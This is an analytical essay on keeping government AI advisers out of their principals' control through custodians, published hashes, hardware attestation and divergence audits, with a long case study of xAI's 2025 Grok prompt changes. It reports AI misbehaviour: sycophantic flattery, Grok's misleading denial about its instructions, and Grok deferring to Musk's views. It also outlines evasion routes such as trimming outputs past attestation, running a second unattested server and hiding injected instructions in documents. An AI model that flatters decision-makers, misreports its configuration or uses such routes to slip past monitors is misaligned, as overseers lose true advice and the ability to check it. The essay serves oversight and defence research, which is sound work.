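# AI advisers run by an independent custodian, with attested configurations their principals cannot change

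## What it means for an adviser to be out of its principal's control

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a large language model, that a decision-maker consults before acting. Such use is already common in government. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a figure of 64% of US federal employees using AI daily or several times a week. The person or body that the adviser serves, and that makes the decision, is its principal. The principal's own staff usually configure the adviser and can change its configuration at any time. An adviser is out of its principal's control when the principal can ignore its objections but cannot change the adviser beforehand to stop it from raising them.

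Suppose a head of government is considering a military strike. Her office runs an AI adviser, which reads the plan and the intelligence and replies that the strike will probably fail to achieve its purpose and bring retaliation. Her aides open the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, and add a line about supporting established policy. The adviser still objects, but less strongly. They add another line telling it to leave out speculative risks, and it now recommends the strike. The head of government reads this recommendation and may never learn about the two earlier objections.

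A recent episode comes close to this. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to President Trump in October about press reports that he had asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would celebrate, and US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. The letter, a partisan document, calls the technology "highly manipulable". The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report, notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The parallel is also partial because Grok's settings belonged to Musk's company, so Musk, not Trump, could tilt the advice.

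### Why agreement on demand tells a leader little

Advice informs a decision only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose the head of government starts at even odds that the strike is sound, and that her adviser, left alone, endorses 80% of sound strikes and 30% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement raises her confidence from 50% to about 73%. If the aides keep editing the adviser until it says yes, it endorses every strike, and its endorsement leaves her at 50%. Even if they overturn only nine in ten objections, whatever their merits, the adviser endorses 98% of sound strikes and 93% of unsound ones, and its endorsement should raise her confidence only to 51%. An objection that survived would keep its full weight, since it would still be three and a half times as likely for an unsound strike as for a sound one, but the aides are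 trying to eliminate objections.

This arithmetic assumes that she knows about the editing. If she doesn't, she is worse off than with no adviser. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the examples a system supplies but wrongly believes that they come from the world, when the system picks them to fit the user's existing hypothesis. Each example makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth. Yarhi-Milo (2026) similarly warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

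Nobody has to edit anything for some of this to happen. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to match its user's views even when they are wrong, can come out of ordinary training, and *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) treats it as an emerging risk in the systems that armed forces use for targeting and planning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a small formal model of it. The adviser sends each user a message made up of the truth, some random error and a tilt of size $\beta$ towards that user's leaning. The user expects a tilt of $\hat\beta$ and subtracts it. Take two users who lean in opposite directions, start $\Delta\mu$ apart and give the advice a weight of $w$. After hearing it, the distance between them changes by

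$$w\,[\,2(\beta-\hat\beta)-\Delta\mu\,].$$

When both users foresee the tilt exactly, the advice draws them together by $w\,\Delta\mu$, just as honest advice would. Once the unforeseen part of the tilt exceeds half their starting distance, the advice pushes them further apart. Uncertainty about the size of the tilt acts like extra noise, so a sensible user also relies less on the adviser. Both results favour making an adviser's settings public, since users can correct for a tilt they know about. Publicity alone would not fix the strike example, because the adviser's answer there no longer varies with the facts, so correcting for the tilt would recover no information about them.

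Some edits to an adviser's instructions are proper. The principal's aides may know that the adviser is working from an outdated map, or that an ally has privately promised support. A flat ban on edits would prevent such corrections and make the adviser worse. But an edit that corrects the adviser looks the same from outside as one that suppresses its advice, because in both cases someone changes the instructions and the answer changes. The important questions are who approves the edit and whether that person wants a particular answer.

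### What there is to change

The system prompt is the obvious target because it is plain prose that takes no technical skill to rewrite. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate sycophantic assistants in everyday tasks, includes a prompt that instructs the model to agree with the user "even if you have doubts" and to back down when the user pushes back. Another prompt calls for a reassuring, confident tone with few expressions of doubt. In a briefing on the strike, this gentler instruction might be harder to catch, because the objection could still appear in a subordinate clause.

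The adviser's configuration is everything besides the user's question that shapes an answer, and the prompt is one of its several layers. The last row of the table adds the question itself, because aides can also use it to shape the answer.

| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, which fix the model's knowledge and habits | The developer; also the customer, if it holds a copy or can pay for further training |
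| System prompt | Standing instructions on role, tone and limits | The organisation deploying the adviser, often beneath instructions from the developer |
| Retrieved documents | Files and search results that reach the model along with the question | Whoever runs the document store, usually the principal's staff |
| Filters | Separate programs that block or rewrite questions and answers | The developer or the hosting company, sometimes the deploying organisation |
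| Steering | Direct adjustment of the model's internal signals while it runs, for example towards agreement | Whoever runs the model on their own machines |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of each word, and how many drafts the system produces | The host, or the programmers of the application |
| The user's framing | The wording of the question, and what it omits | The principal and the aides |

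Aides who lose access to one layer can tamper with another. If they can't change the prompt, they can remove the pessimistic damage assessment from the document store. They can also repeat the question until they get the answer they want. If the adviser endorses the strike in one run out of ten, twenty runs give an 88% chance of at least one endorsement, and the aides can print only that one. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a design for checking an AI agent's output, treats the host, the party controlling the machine on which the agent runs, as the main adversary. A malicious host can swap the model, tamper with its inputs, suppress its outputs or disclose only selected ones. Taking the prompt away from the aides would therefore achieve very little if they still controlled the server.

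The last row of the table differs from the others because no outside body can fix the principal's questions in advance. If a principal says "make the strongest case for this strike", even an adviser that no one has tampered with will make a strong case. The most anyone can do is keep the question with the answer, so that a later reader can see what produced it. House Judiciary Committee Democrats ask for a version of this when they argue that the law requires a president to preserve his prompts, along with the chatbots' replies, as presidential records.

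### The four parts of the remedy

One proposed remedy removes the principal's control over every layer except the user's framing. It starts with an independent custodian, a body that runs the adviser and controls changes to it. The principal's aides may ask for a new instruction, but the custodian decides whether to make the change and records the request. The remedy therefore depends heavily on who the custodian is, because it may be captured and come to serve the principal, the supplier or itself instead of its mandate. A custodian also doesn't prevent adviser shopping, in which the principal consults several systems and reports only the agreeable one.

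The second part, a published configuration, guards against quiet changes by the custodian, including changes made as a favour to the principal. The custodian can keep a classified prompt or a company's weights private by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes a similar approach to private prompts. The owner publishes a commitment, and a verifier checks the prompt actually used against it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) covers proprietary weights, using an open-source server that computes the hash of whatever weights it has loaded and adds that hash to the evidence it sends out.

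A matching hash proves that the configuration has not changed, but not that it was good in the first place. If the approved prompt already told the adviser to support government policy, every check would still pass. Someone whom outsiders trust therefore has to read the configuration, or at least test it. *Attestable Audit* describes a test in which an auditor runs a benchmark on the model's weights and certifies the score against their hash, so that anyone who later sees the hash can rely on the score. The paper's example is a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. A benchmark of willingness to object to bad plans could presumably work the same way, if someone built a convincing one.

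Remote attestation, the third part, guards against publishing one configuration and running another. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. As code and settings load into the TEE, the hardware computes a hash of them, called the measurement, and signs it with a key held in the chip. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the published one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard roles: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. For the strike, the attester would be the custodian's server, the verifier would be a technical inspector, and the relying party would be the head of government or a legislative committee later reviewing the decision.

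Ordinary logs cannot prove that an adviser's configuration is unchanged. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that every field in a software log comes from the same software whose integrity is in doubt. An operator could swap the model or switch off a safety filter and still produce a complete, correctly signed record. Signing the answers has a similar limitation. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of hosted language models, states that it does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems.

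*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that, before an agent acts, compares the agent's model, web-search tool and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions, and halts on any mismatch. The check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for substituted models, from 81% to 100% for poisoned tools, and from 27% to 100% for replaced system prompts. The perfect scores are not very surprising, because a hash either matches or it doesn't. The 27% is the share of cases in which the model itself refused to follow the tampered prompt, so the new instructions took effect in nearly three cases out of four. A well-trained adviser left to resist the aides by itself can be expected to provide roughly that much protection, and perhaps less against edits as bland as "leave out speculative risks".

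Attestation also shifts trust rather than removing the need for it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a mathematical alternative, objects that the checker must rely on the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Attestation also works only on particular processors. These are serious reservations for a government whose adversaries include other states, but they matter less when the threat is a few aides who might edit the adviser's configuration.

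The fourth part, the divergence audit, is meant to catch what the measurement misses. The auditor separately runs a copy of the approved adviser, called the reference model, asks it and the deployed adviser the same questions, and tests statistically whether their answers differ by more than chance. For example, aides could leave the TEE alone but install a small program between it and the head of government's screen that trims the adviser's objections. The attestation would still be valid, but the answers on the screen would differ from the reference model's. The auditor could detect this by sampling answers at the screen, but not at the server. The audit can't detect a flaw in the approved adviser itself, because both copies would have it.

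### Who has argued for something like this

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the broadest case for keeping government AI from answering to one person. It argues that even dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, and that those people's reluctance has checked power throughout history. AI systems loyal to a single leader would remove that check, and leaders have reasons to want such systems whether or not they mean to seize power. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president demands that AI across the executive branch put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. An adviser's objection to a strike is a small example of the kind of check that human reluctance has provided.

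Forethought recommends safeguards including rules on what government AI may do, third-party audits for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against an AI company's senior executives. It also suggests hashing a model's weights right after training, storing the hash in several safe places and checking it regularly, which is close to a published configuration. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but answers that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and that many people who would seize power are opportunists whom modest obstacles would deter. That answer fits the strike example rather well, because the present obstacle there is a few minutes of typing, and a custodian would replace it with a recorded request that somebody can refuse.

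But Forethought also recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. It describes a scenario in which officers hack the one AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone a coup has already succeeded. A single adviser run by a custodian for a whole government would be open to the same attack.

Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends procurement rules in law, comprehensive logging of government AI use, more capacity for the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of the US Congress) to examine national security deployments, and tests of whether a model resists flattery and pressure. AI companies are badly placed to police government customers, whose contracts often forbid the companies to retain any data, and legislatures often lack access and technical capacity.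 The post also argues that alignment, getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, is not enough, because a perfectly aligned system might serve someone staging a coup. The strike adviser has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it is working as designed when it follows the aides' third prompt.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), approach the question from information security. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They worry most about poisoned training data, but they also discuss attackers who swap a model's weights or its system prompt. They propose guarding against swapped weights with regular checks of the running model against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, and with independent verification before deployment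 that the model is the one the organisation authorised. These proposals cover much of the technical half of the four-part design.

Their approach covers only "unauthorized" changes, and the attackers they have in mind are foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups. When a head of government's staff adjust an adviser that her own office runs, they don't fit easily into any of these groups, because they have full authority to make the change. An integrity check would compare the third prompt with the version her office had approved that morning and report a match. Giving that authority to a custodian instead makes an edit by the aides unauthorized, so the technical checks can detect it.

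None of these works proposes that a third party host the adviser. Forethought's two pieces rely on rules, oversight and audits, and Banerjee and Aarne on audits and technical verification. No known deployed system combines all four parts. Different people have built and tested the parts separately, mostly against outside attackers or dishonest suppliers. *ATI*'s figures come from trials on a software agent with a search tool, and they don't show how well a custodian would resist a head of government who asked for a change.

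## Grok, 2025: a chatbot whose owner published its instructions and kept changing them

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an unusually well-documented case of an owner rewriting an AI system's instructions. People can use it on its own site or call it into a conversation on the social network X. Musk often complained on X about Grok's answers, and xAI often changed its system prompt soon afterwards. He thus combined two roles from the strike example, the leader who dislikes an answer and the aides who can edit the adviser until it gives another. But xAI also published most of Grok's prompts, so outsiders could load the old versions and measure each change's effect.

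### The May change and xAI's promises

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person, who had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

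When CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok said no. That answer was misleading at best, given xAI's explanation, and it shows why nobody can audit an adviser by asking it about its own instructions.

A similar episode had occurred in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources saying that Musk and President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. He added, in a post he later deleted, that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the software developer Willison, reproduces the post.

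After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a set of safety grades for AI companies. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* nonetheless called xAI's publication a first for a frontier AI company.

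These promises mainly dealt with a rogue employee. The changes that followed in the summer mostly came from the company itself.

### The July reversals

In June a user on X objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions also told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. One user said Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

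Then Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and took it offline for a time. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, xAI said an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of surrounding posts, including extremist ones.

The first update after this episode moved Grok's political answers sharply to the left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. The move lasted only days. On 11 July xAI told Grok to act more independently and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. In The Decoder's example of the effect, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially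 infinite" genders, but by 11 July what looked like the same chatbot called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that there were two.

Grok 4, a model that xAI released the same month, had a different problem. It sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the news agency AFP asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it reviewed Musk's posts before replying, according to an AFP report that SpaceDaily carried. On the New York mayoral election, it studied polls, turned to Musk's posts, and noted that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". It did not mention Musk in most of AFP's tests.

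xAI's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and posted the change on GitHub. If this account is right, nobody had told Grok to defer to Musk. The habit came from the model's training combined with its search tool, and someone who read only the published prompt would have had no reason to suspect it.

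### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of how the prompt changes had affected Grok's answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a survey research organisation, to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers. They loaded the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports thousands of responses, which would mean dozens for each question.

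One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics", but under the 6 July prompt it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed the answers to more than half the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The Times also reported that answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Other accounts are less precise about this leftward shift. The Decoder, for example, says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which would be true even if those answers had not moved.

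The reporters also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. This shows that the public chatbot's slant came largely from the prompt rather than the underlying model.

The count of answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Out of 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21 answers moved right and "about a third" means around 14 moved left, so at most half a dozen did not change. If 35 answers moved, and each was equally likely to go right or left, 21 or more would go right about 16% of the time. A count above 21 would be stronger evidence. The split by subject and the changes to particular answers soon after Musk complained about them are harder to explain by chance.

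The third that moved left also suggests that a prompt gives only imprecise control. In the Times article, as quoted by eWeek, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said Grok is "not that easy to control" and pointed out that it criticises Musk every day. An aide who edits an adviser to favour a strike might also change its advice on sanctions or the budget without meaning to. An auditor who asks about those subjects would then have a better chance of noticing the edit.

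The Times had in effect carried out an informal divergence audit. Its reporters asked the same questions under different configurations and compared the answers, using the earlier prompts and the business version as baselines. They could do this because xAI had published the prompts. Without the text of the May prompt, they would have needed answers saved from May, and they could not have told whether a difference came from a new prompt or a new model. The audit was informal because the newspaper chose the questions itself and no rule set how large a difference would oblige xAI to act. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) turned the same kind of comparison into an automated statistical test. In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, the test correctly classified all 50 pairs of answer sets as changed or unchanged.

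Survey questions that don't reveal the user's politics can still miss a bias that appears only for certain users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the simulated user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk. Grok 3 shifted its answers on abortion towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. An auditor checking a head of government's adviser would therefore need to ask questions the way that leader would, with her known views included in the conversation.

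### What the published prompts left out

The Times test depended on xAI having posted the prompts it actually used, and in July the company had not always done so. In explaining the antisemitic posts, xAI quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to automate this.

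Automatic copying would prevent careless omissions, but readers would still have to trust xAI that the posted text was the text in use. Remote attestation is meant to let them verify this. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* also describes the published files as templates, so the system fills in parts of the text when it runs. A full check would have to cover the finished prompt as well as the template.

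Some prompts also became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for various characters, including one whose job was to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. The Future of Life Institute's list of the prompts that xAI had published does not include these personas. If an official adviser's published prompts had a similar omission, the principal's office could have a second, unpublished version that only it used.

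Even a complete and accurate record would not have let anyone outside xAI refuse a change. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite themes. The review that xAI had promised in May could stop an employee from acting alone, but the reviewers worked for Musk. The public could comment on GitHub, where the prompt project had 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits by September 2026.

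If Grok had had an independent custodian, Musk's complaint would have been a request that the custodian could refuse. The request would have been hard to judge, because no fact settles what most threatens Western civilisation. The custodian could have asked why the old answer was worse than the new one, recorded the reply, and perhaps instructed Grok to set out several views instead of choosing one.

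The GitHub project also covered only prompts. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to be used in training Grok. PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Nobody could learn from the published prompts whether any of this material was used in training, how it affected the model's weights, or what changed in the search system that supplied Grok with posts and news. Timoneda notes that because developers disclose only part of the process, an outsider usually cannot tell whether training, a prompt or a filter produced a given answer.

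### xAI's side of the argument

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and it has a reasonable case for editing the chatbot to get there. A model that nobody has edited for politics isn't neutral by default. Kröger and Barkett cite a series of studies in which language models lean left on social issues, and Timoneda cites one that places 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. Researchers attribute the lean partly to training data and partly to training methods that reward answers people find kind and fair, according to eWeek. If Grok began with such a lean, then some of the rightward movement in the Times test may have been a correction. The test measured which way the answers moved, and a move to the right can make an answer more accurate or less.

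A company is also entitled to change its own product, as a newspaper's owner may change its editorial line. xAI's rivals shape their chatbots' politics too, and most of them disclose less. The Future of Life Institute found no transparency about deployed system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or four other developers, and even Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. The Times could not have run the same test on ChatGPT's past prompts, because OpenAI had not published them. xAI drew criticism partly because it had been more open than its competitors.

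This defence works better for editing in general than for the edits of that summer. Someone trying to remove a bias would measure it across many questions, make a change and measure again. Musk reacted to single answers he disliked, calling one "idiotic", and xAI's prompt changed direction several times within ten days. The owner's right to edit is also much less reassuring when the product advises a government. An agency using the business version of Grok would have avoided the July prompts, but it could still have received new weights unless its contract fixed the version.

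### The public prompts in 2026

The published prompts have since fallen out of date. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated three other projects that month but had not updated the prompt project since 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025 and still describes the releases as regular. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems.

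Newer prompts have reached outsiders through leaks. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine*, a study of about 250 leaked prompt files, compares Grok 4's prompt, which included the phrase "politically incorrect", with Grok 4.3's, which includes a request for answers that are "not partisan". The newer wording is more neutral, but it is only a statement of what the developer wants, and in Timoneda's conversations Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservative users and not liberal ones.

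SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, and the combined company has again responded to an incident with disclosure. In July 2026 users discovered that its coding tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company's cloud storage, in one case including passwords and private photographs. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's code (Willison 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). Such disclosure can calm a scandal, but the company can stop it once attention moves elsewhere.

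The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a firmer basis. It asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The prompt that xAI gave Grok on 11 July 2025 lasted four days, so such a report would need frequent updates to be of much use to an auditor.

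## An attested grant evaluator: proving which model and instructions produced an answer

Readers of xAI's published prompts had to trust the company's claim that Grok was running them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary at a public science funder that uses a language model to score grant proposals before a human panel decides. The funder wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret, because applicants who knew them would write for the model instead of doing better science. But a rejected applicant may fairly ask whether the declared model and rubric produced her score. The same conflict arises with a government adviser if its instructions are classified and a legislature wants to know that nobody has changed them.

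The design is a proposal that has not been deployed, and the paper reports no implementation or measurements. Other teams have built and timed several of the design's components.

### Four parties and six threats

The applicant submits a proposal and wants a high score. The agency runs the evaluation and holds the rubric. The model provider supplies the weights and the machines, unless the agency runs its own model. An auditor or appeal board independent of the agency may check any single evaluation. In the strike example, the custodian takes the agency's place, a legislative committee could be the auditor, and the aides who send in the plan and the intelligence correspond roughly to the applicant. The match is loose in one respect, because an applicant keeps a copy of her proposal and will complain if the agency alters it, but there may be nobody to complain about a document the aides left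 out.

Bicakci lists six threats, and each has a counterpart in the head of government's office.

| Threat | In the grant office | In the strike example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | An applicant who knows how the model scores writes to please it | Aides learn which phrasings soften the adviser's objections |
| Prompt injection | An applicant hides instructions in the file, for example in white text | Someone plants an instruction in an intelligence report |
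| Tampering with the output | An insider changes the scores afterwards | Aides cut the objection before printing the advice |
| Wrong model or rubric | The office runs something other than the approved version | Aides edit the system prompt |
| Input silencing | Someone filters the proposal before the model reads it | Aides delete pages from the damage assessment |
| Breach by the host | The cloud operator reads the weights or the rubric | The hosting company reads the war plan |

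Secrecy is the only defence against gaming, and the defence against prompt injection is partial because nobody can list every way to hide an instruction in a document. The hashes and signatures mainly protect against tampering, wrong versions and silencing.

### The signed record

A proposal passes through five layers. The intake layer runs outside the TEE. It hashes the file as the applicant sent it, removes anything a human reader would not see, such as metadata and comments, and hashes the cleaned text. It also searches for phrases like "assign maximum score" and lists any it finds in a report that stays with the record.

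In the second layer the TEE starts up and measures what it has loaded: the program that runs the model, the weights, the rubric, the prompt template and the settings that matter for security. The third joins the prompt, the rubric and the cleaned proposal into one input, hashes it, runs the model and hashes the output. The fourth gathers the evidence into a record,

$$\mathcal{E}=\{H_{\text{orig}},\,H_{\text{can}},\,H_I,\,H_O,\,M,\,A,\,\tau,\,O\}.$$

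Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_{\text{can}}$ are the hashes of the original and cleaned files, $H_I$ is the hash of the full input, and $H_O$ is the hash of the output $O$. $M$ is the measurement, $A$ is the hardware's signed report, and $\tau$ is a timestamp from an outside authority. The TEE signs the record with a key it created for that session. The fifth layer writes the signed record to a log that its operator can extend but can't rewrite without being detected. The human panel receives a copy of the record alongside the proposal.

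If a rejected applicant appeals, the board hashes her copy of the proposal and compares the result with $H_{\text{orig}}$. It then repeats the cleaning on that copy and compares the new hash with $H_{\text{can}}$. Next it checks $M$ against the approved value, then hashes the score report she received and compares the result with $H_O$. A mismatch at the first comparison means that the office evaluated a different file, and a mismatch at the last means that someone altered the report.

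The board has to redo the cleaning itself because that step runs outside the TEE, where the hardware cannot attest to it. The board should also start from the applicant's copy of the file. Bicakci's list of checks uses the copy in the agency's submission system, which a dishonest agency could replace before hashing it.

The hash $H_I$ covers the finished prompt, which Grok's published templates did not show. However, only someone with access to the secret prompt and rubric can recompute the hash.

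### Checking the hardware's report

The record is worth little unless $A$ is genuine and current. A verifier working independently of the agency obtains and checks it as follows.

1. The verifier picks a large random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the time.
3. The verifier traces the signature. One certificate ties the signing key to a particular genuine chip, another vouches for that certificate, and so on up to a root key belonging to the manufacturer, which the verifier already holds. This is the signature chain.
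4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the reference manifest, a signed list of the approved hashes of model, rubric, prompt template and runtime. The agency publishes the manifest when it adopts its policy, so it can't redefine "approved" afterwards.

Without the signature chain, the operator could sign reports with its own key. The nonce prevents it from saving a valid report, editing the prompt and then giving the old report to anyone who asks.

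The operator could still get past all of these checks by running the approved adviser on one server, which answers the verifier, and an edited one on another, which answers the head of government. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for relay servers that pass requests on to language models. The design blocks this trick by placing a fingerprint of the connection's certificate inside the signed report, so the client can confirm that the machine at the other end of its encrypted connection is the one that passed the checks.

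Large models also run on graphics processors, which need checking too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system whose client requires evidence from both the main processor and the graphics processor before sending any data. A leader's own device can leave some of this checking to an outside verifier. The AI company Cohere documents an arrangement in which such a verifier examines the evidence and issues a signed token, which the service renews periodically.

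Now suppose the aides add their sentence about supporting established policy. A measurement is a chain of hashes. In the usual construction the chip starts from a fixed value $m_0$ and folds in the components one at a time,

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}\,\|\,c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the hash of component $i$ and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Say the runtime comes first, then the weights, the prompt and the settings. The new sentence changes $c_3$, which changes $m_3$ and therefore $m_4$, and the final value no longer matches the manifest. With a 256-bit hash, the odds of an accidental match are one in $2^{256}$.

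Someone still has to act on a failed check in time. A committee that reads the records six months later would learn that the prompt was wrong only after the strike had happened. Xie and colleagues therefore have the client refuse to send anything until the check passes. The journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) does the same, and it has no unchecked service to fall back on. An adviser built this way would show the head of government a failure notice instead of the doctored recommendation.

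### Bringing the weights under the measurement

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 64 gigabytes. It usually loads from disk after the machine has started and the processor has taken its measurement. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs, says in its documentation that this is why the processor does not measure the weights.

The usual solution is to measure a list of hashes instead of the files themselves. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built a system whose measured software contains the expected hashes of the model's weight and configuration files (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). A loader hashes the downloaded files at startup and lets the model run only if all the hashes match. Anyone who swaps the weights must also change the list to pass this check, and that changes the measurement. Tinfoil achieves the same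 result with a read-only disk volume whose hash is in a public configuration file.

A custodian could bind the system prompt in the same way. The scheme depends on the loader working correctly, but the loader is part of the measured software, so inspectors can read it.

### A smaller system that has been timed

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and measured its overhead in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a separate program that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI agent. The team tried two guardrails, one that flags unsafe content and another that checks facts by searching the web. The guardrail runs in a TEE, inside an open-source wrapper that the hardware measures. The developer's agent, including its system prompt, loads afterwards and stays private. For each response, the TEE signs the measurement together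 with a hash of the question and answer. The user then checks the measurement and the hash.

When the team tampered with the system, the check caught all 10 attempts to change a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to change a byte of the signed report, and all 100 attempts to alter the response.

Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The paper reports an average of 34%, although its four measured overheads average about 30%. Producing the attestation added roughly 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, 18.5 times as much, but that is only about $140 a month. These figures exclude the heaviest job, running the model, because the agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet and the model ran outside the TEE.

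Proof-of-Guardrail would not catch the aides if they rewrote the system prompt, because the prompt loads after the measurement and every proof would stay valid. A valid proof also doesn't show how well the guardrail works. The content filter in the experiment caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could study the open-source guardrail and find ways round it. They insist that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. For an adviser, Proof-of-Guardrail could support the narrower claim that a program had checked every answer for missing objections before the head of government saw it.

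### Public logs of software

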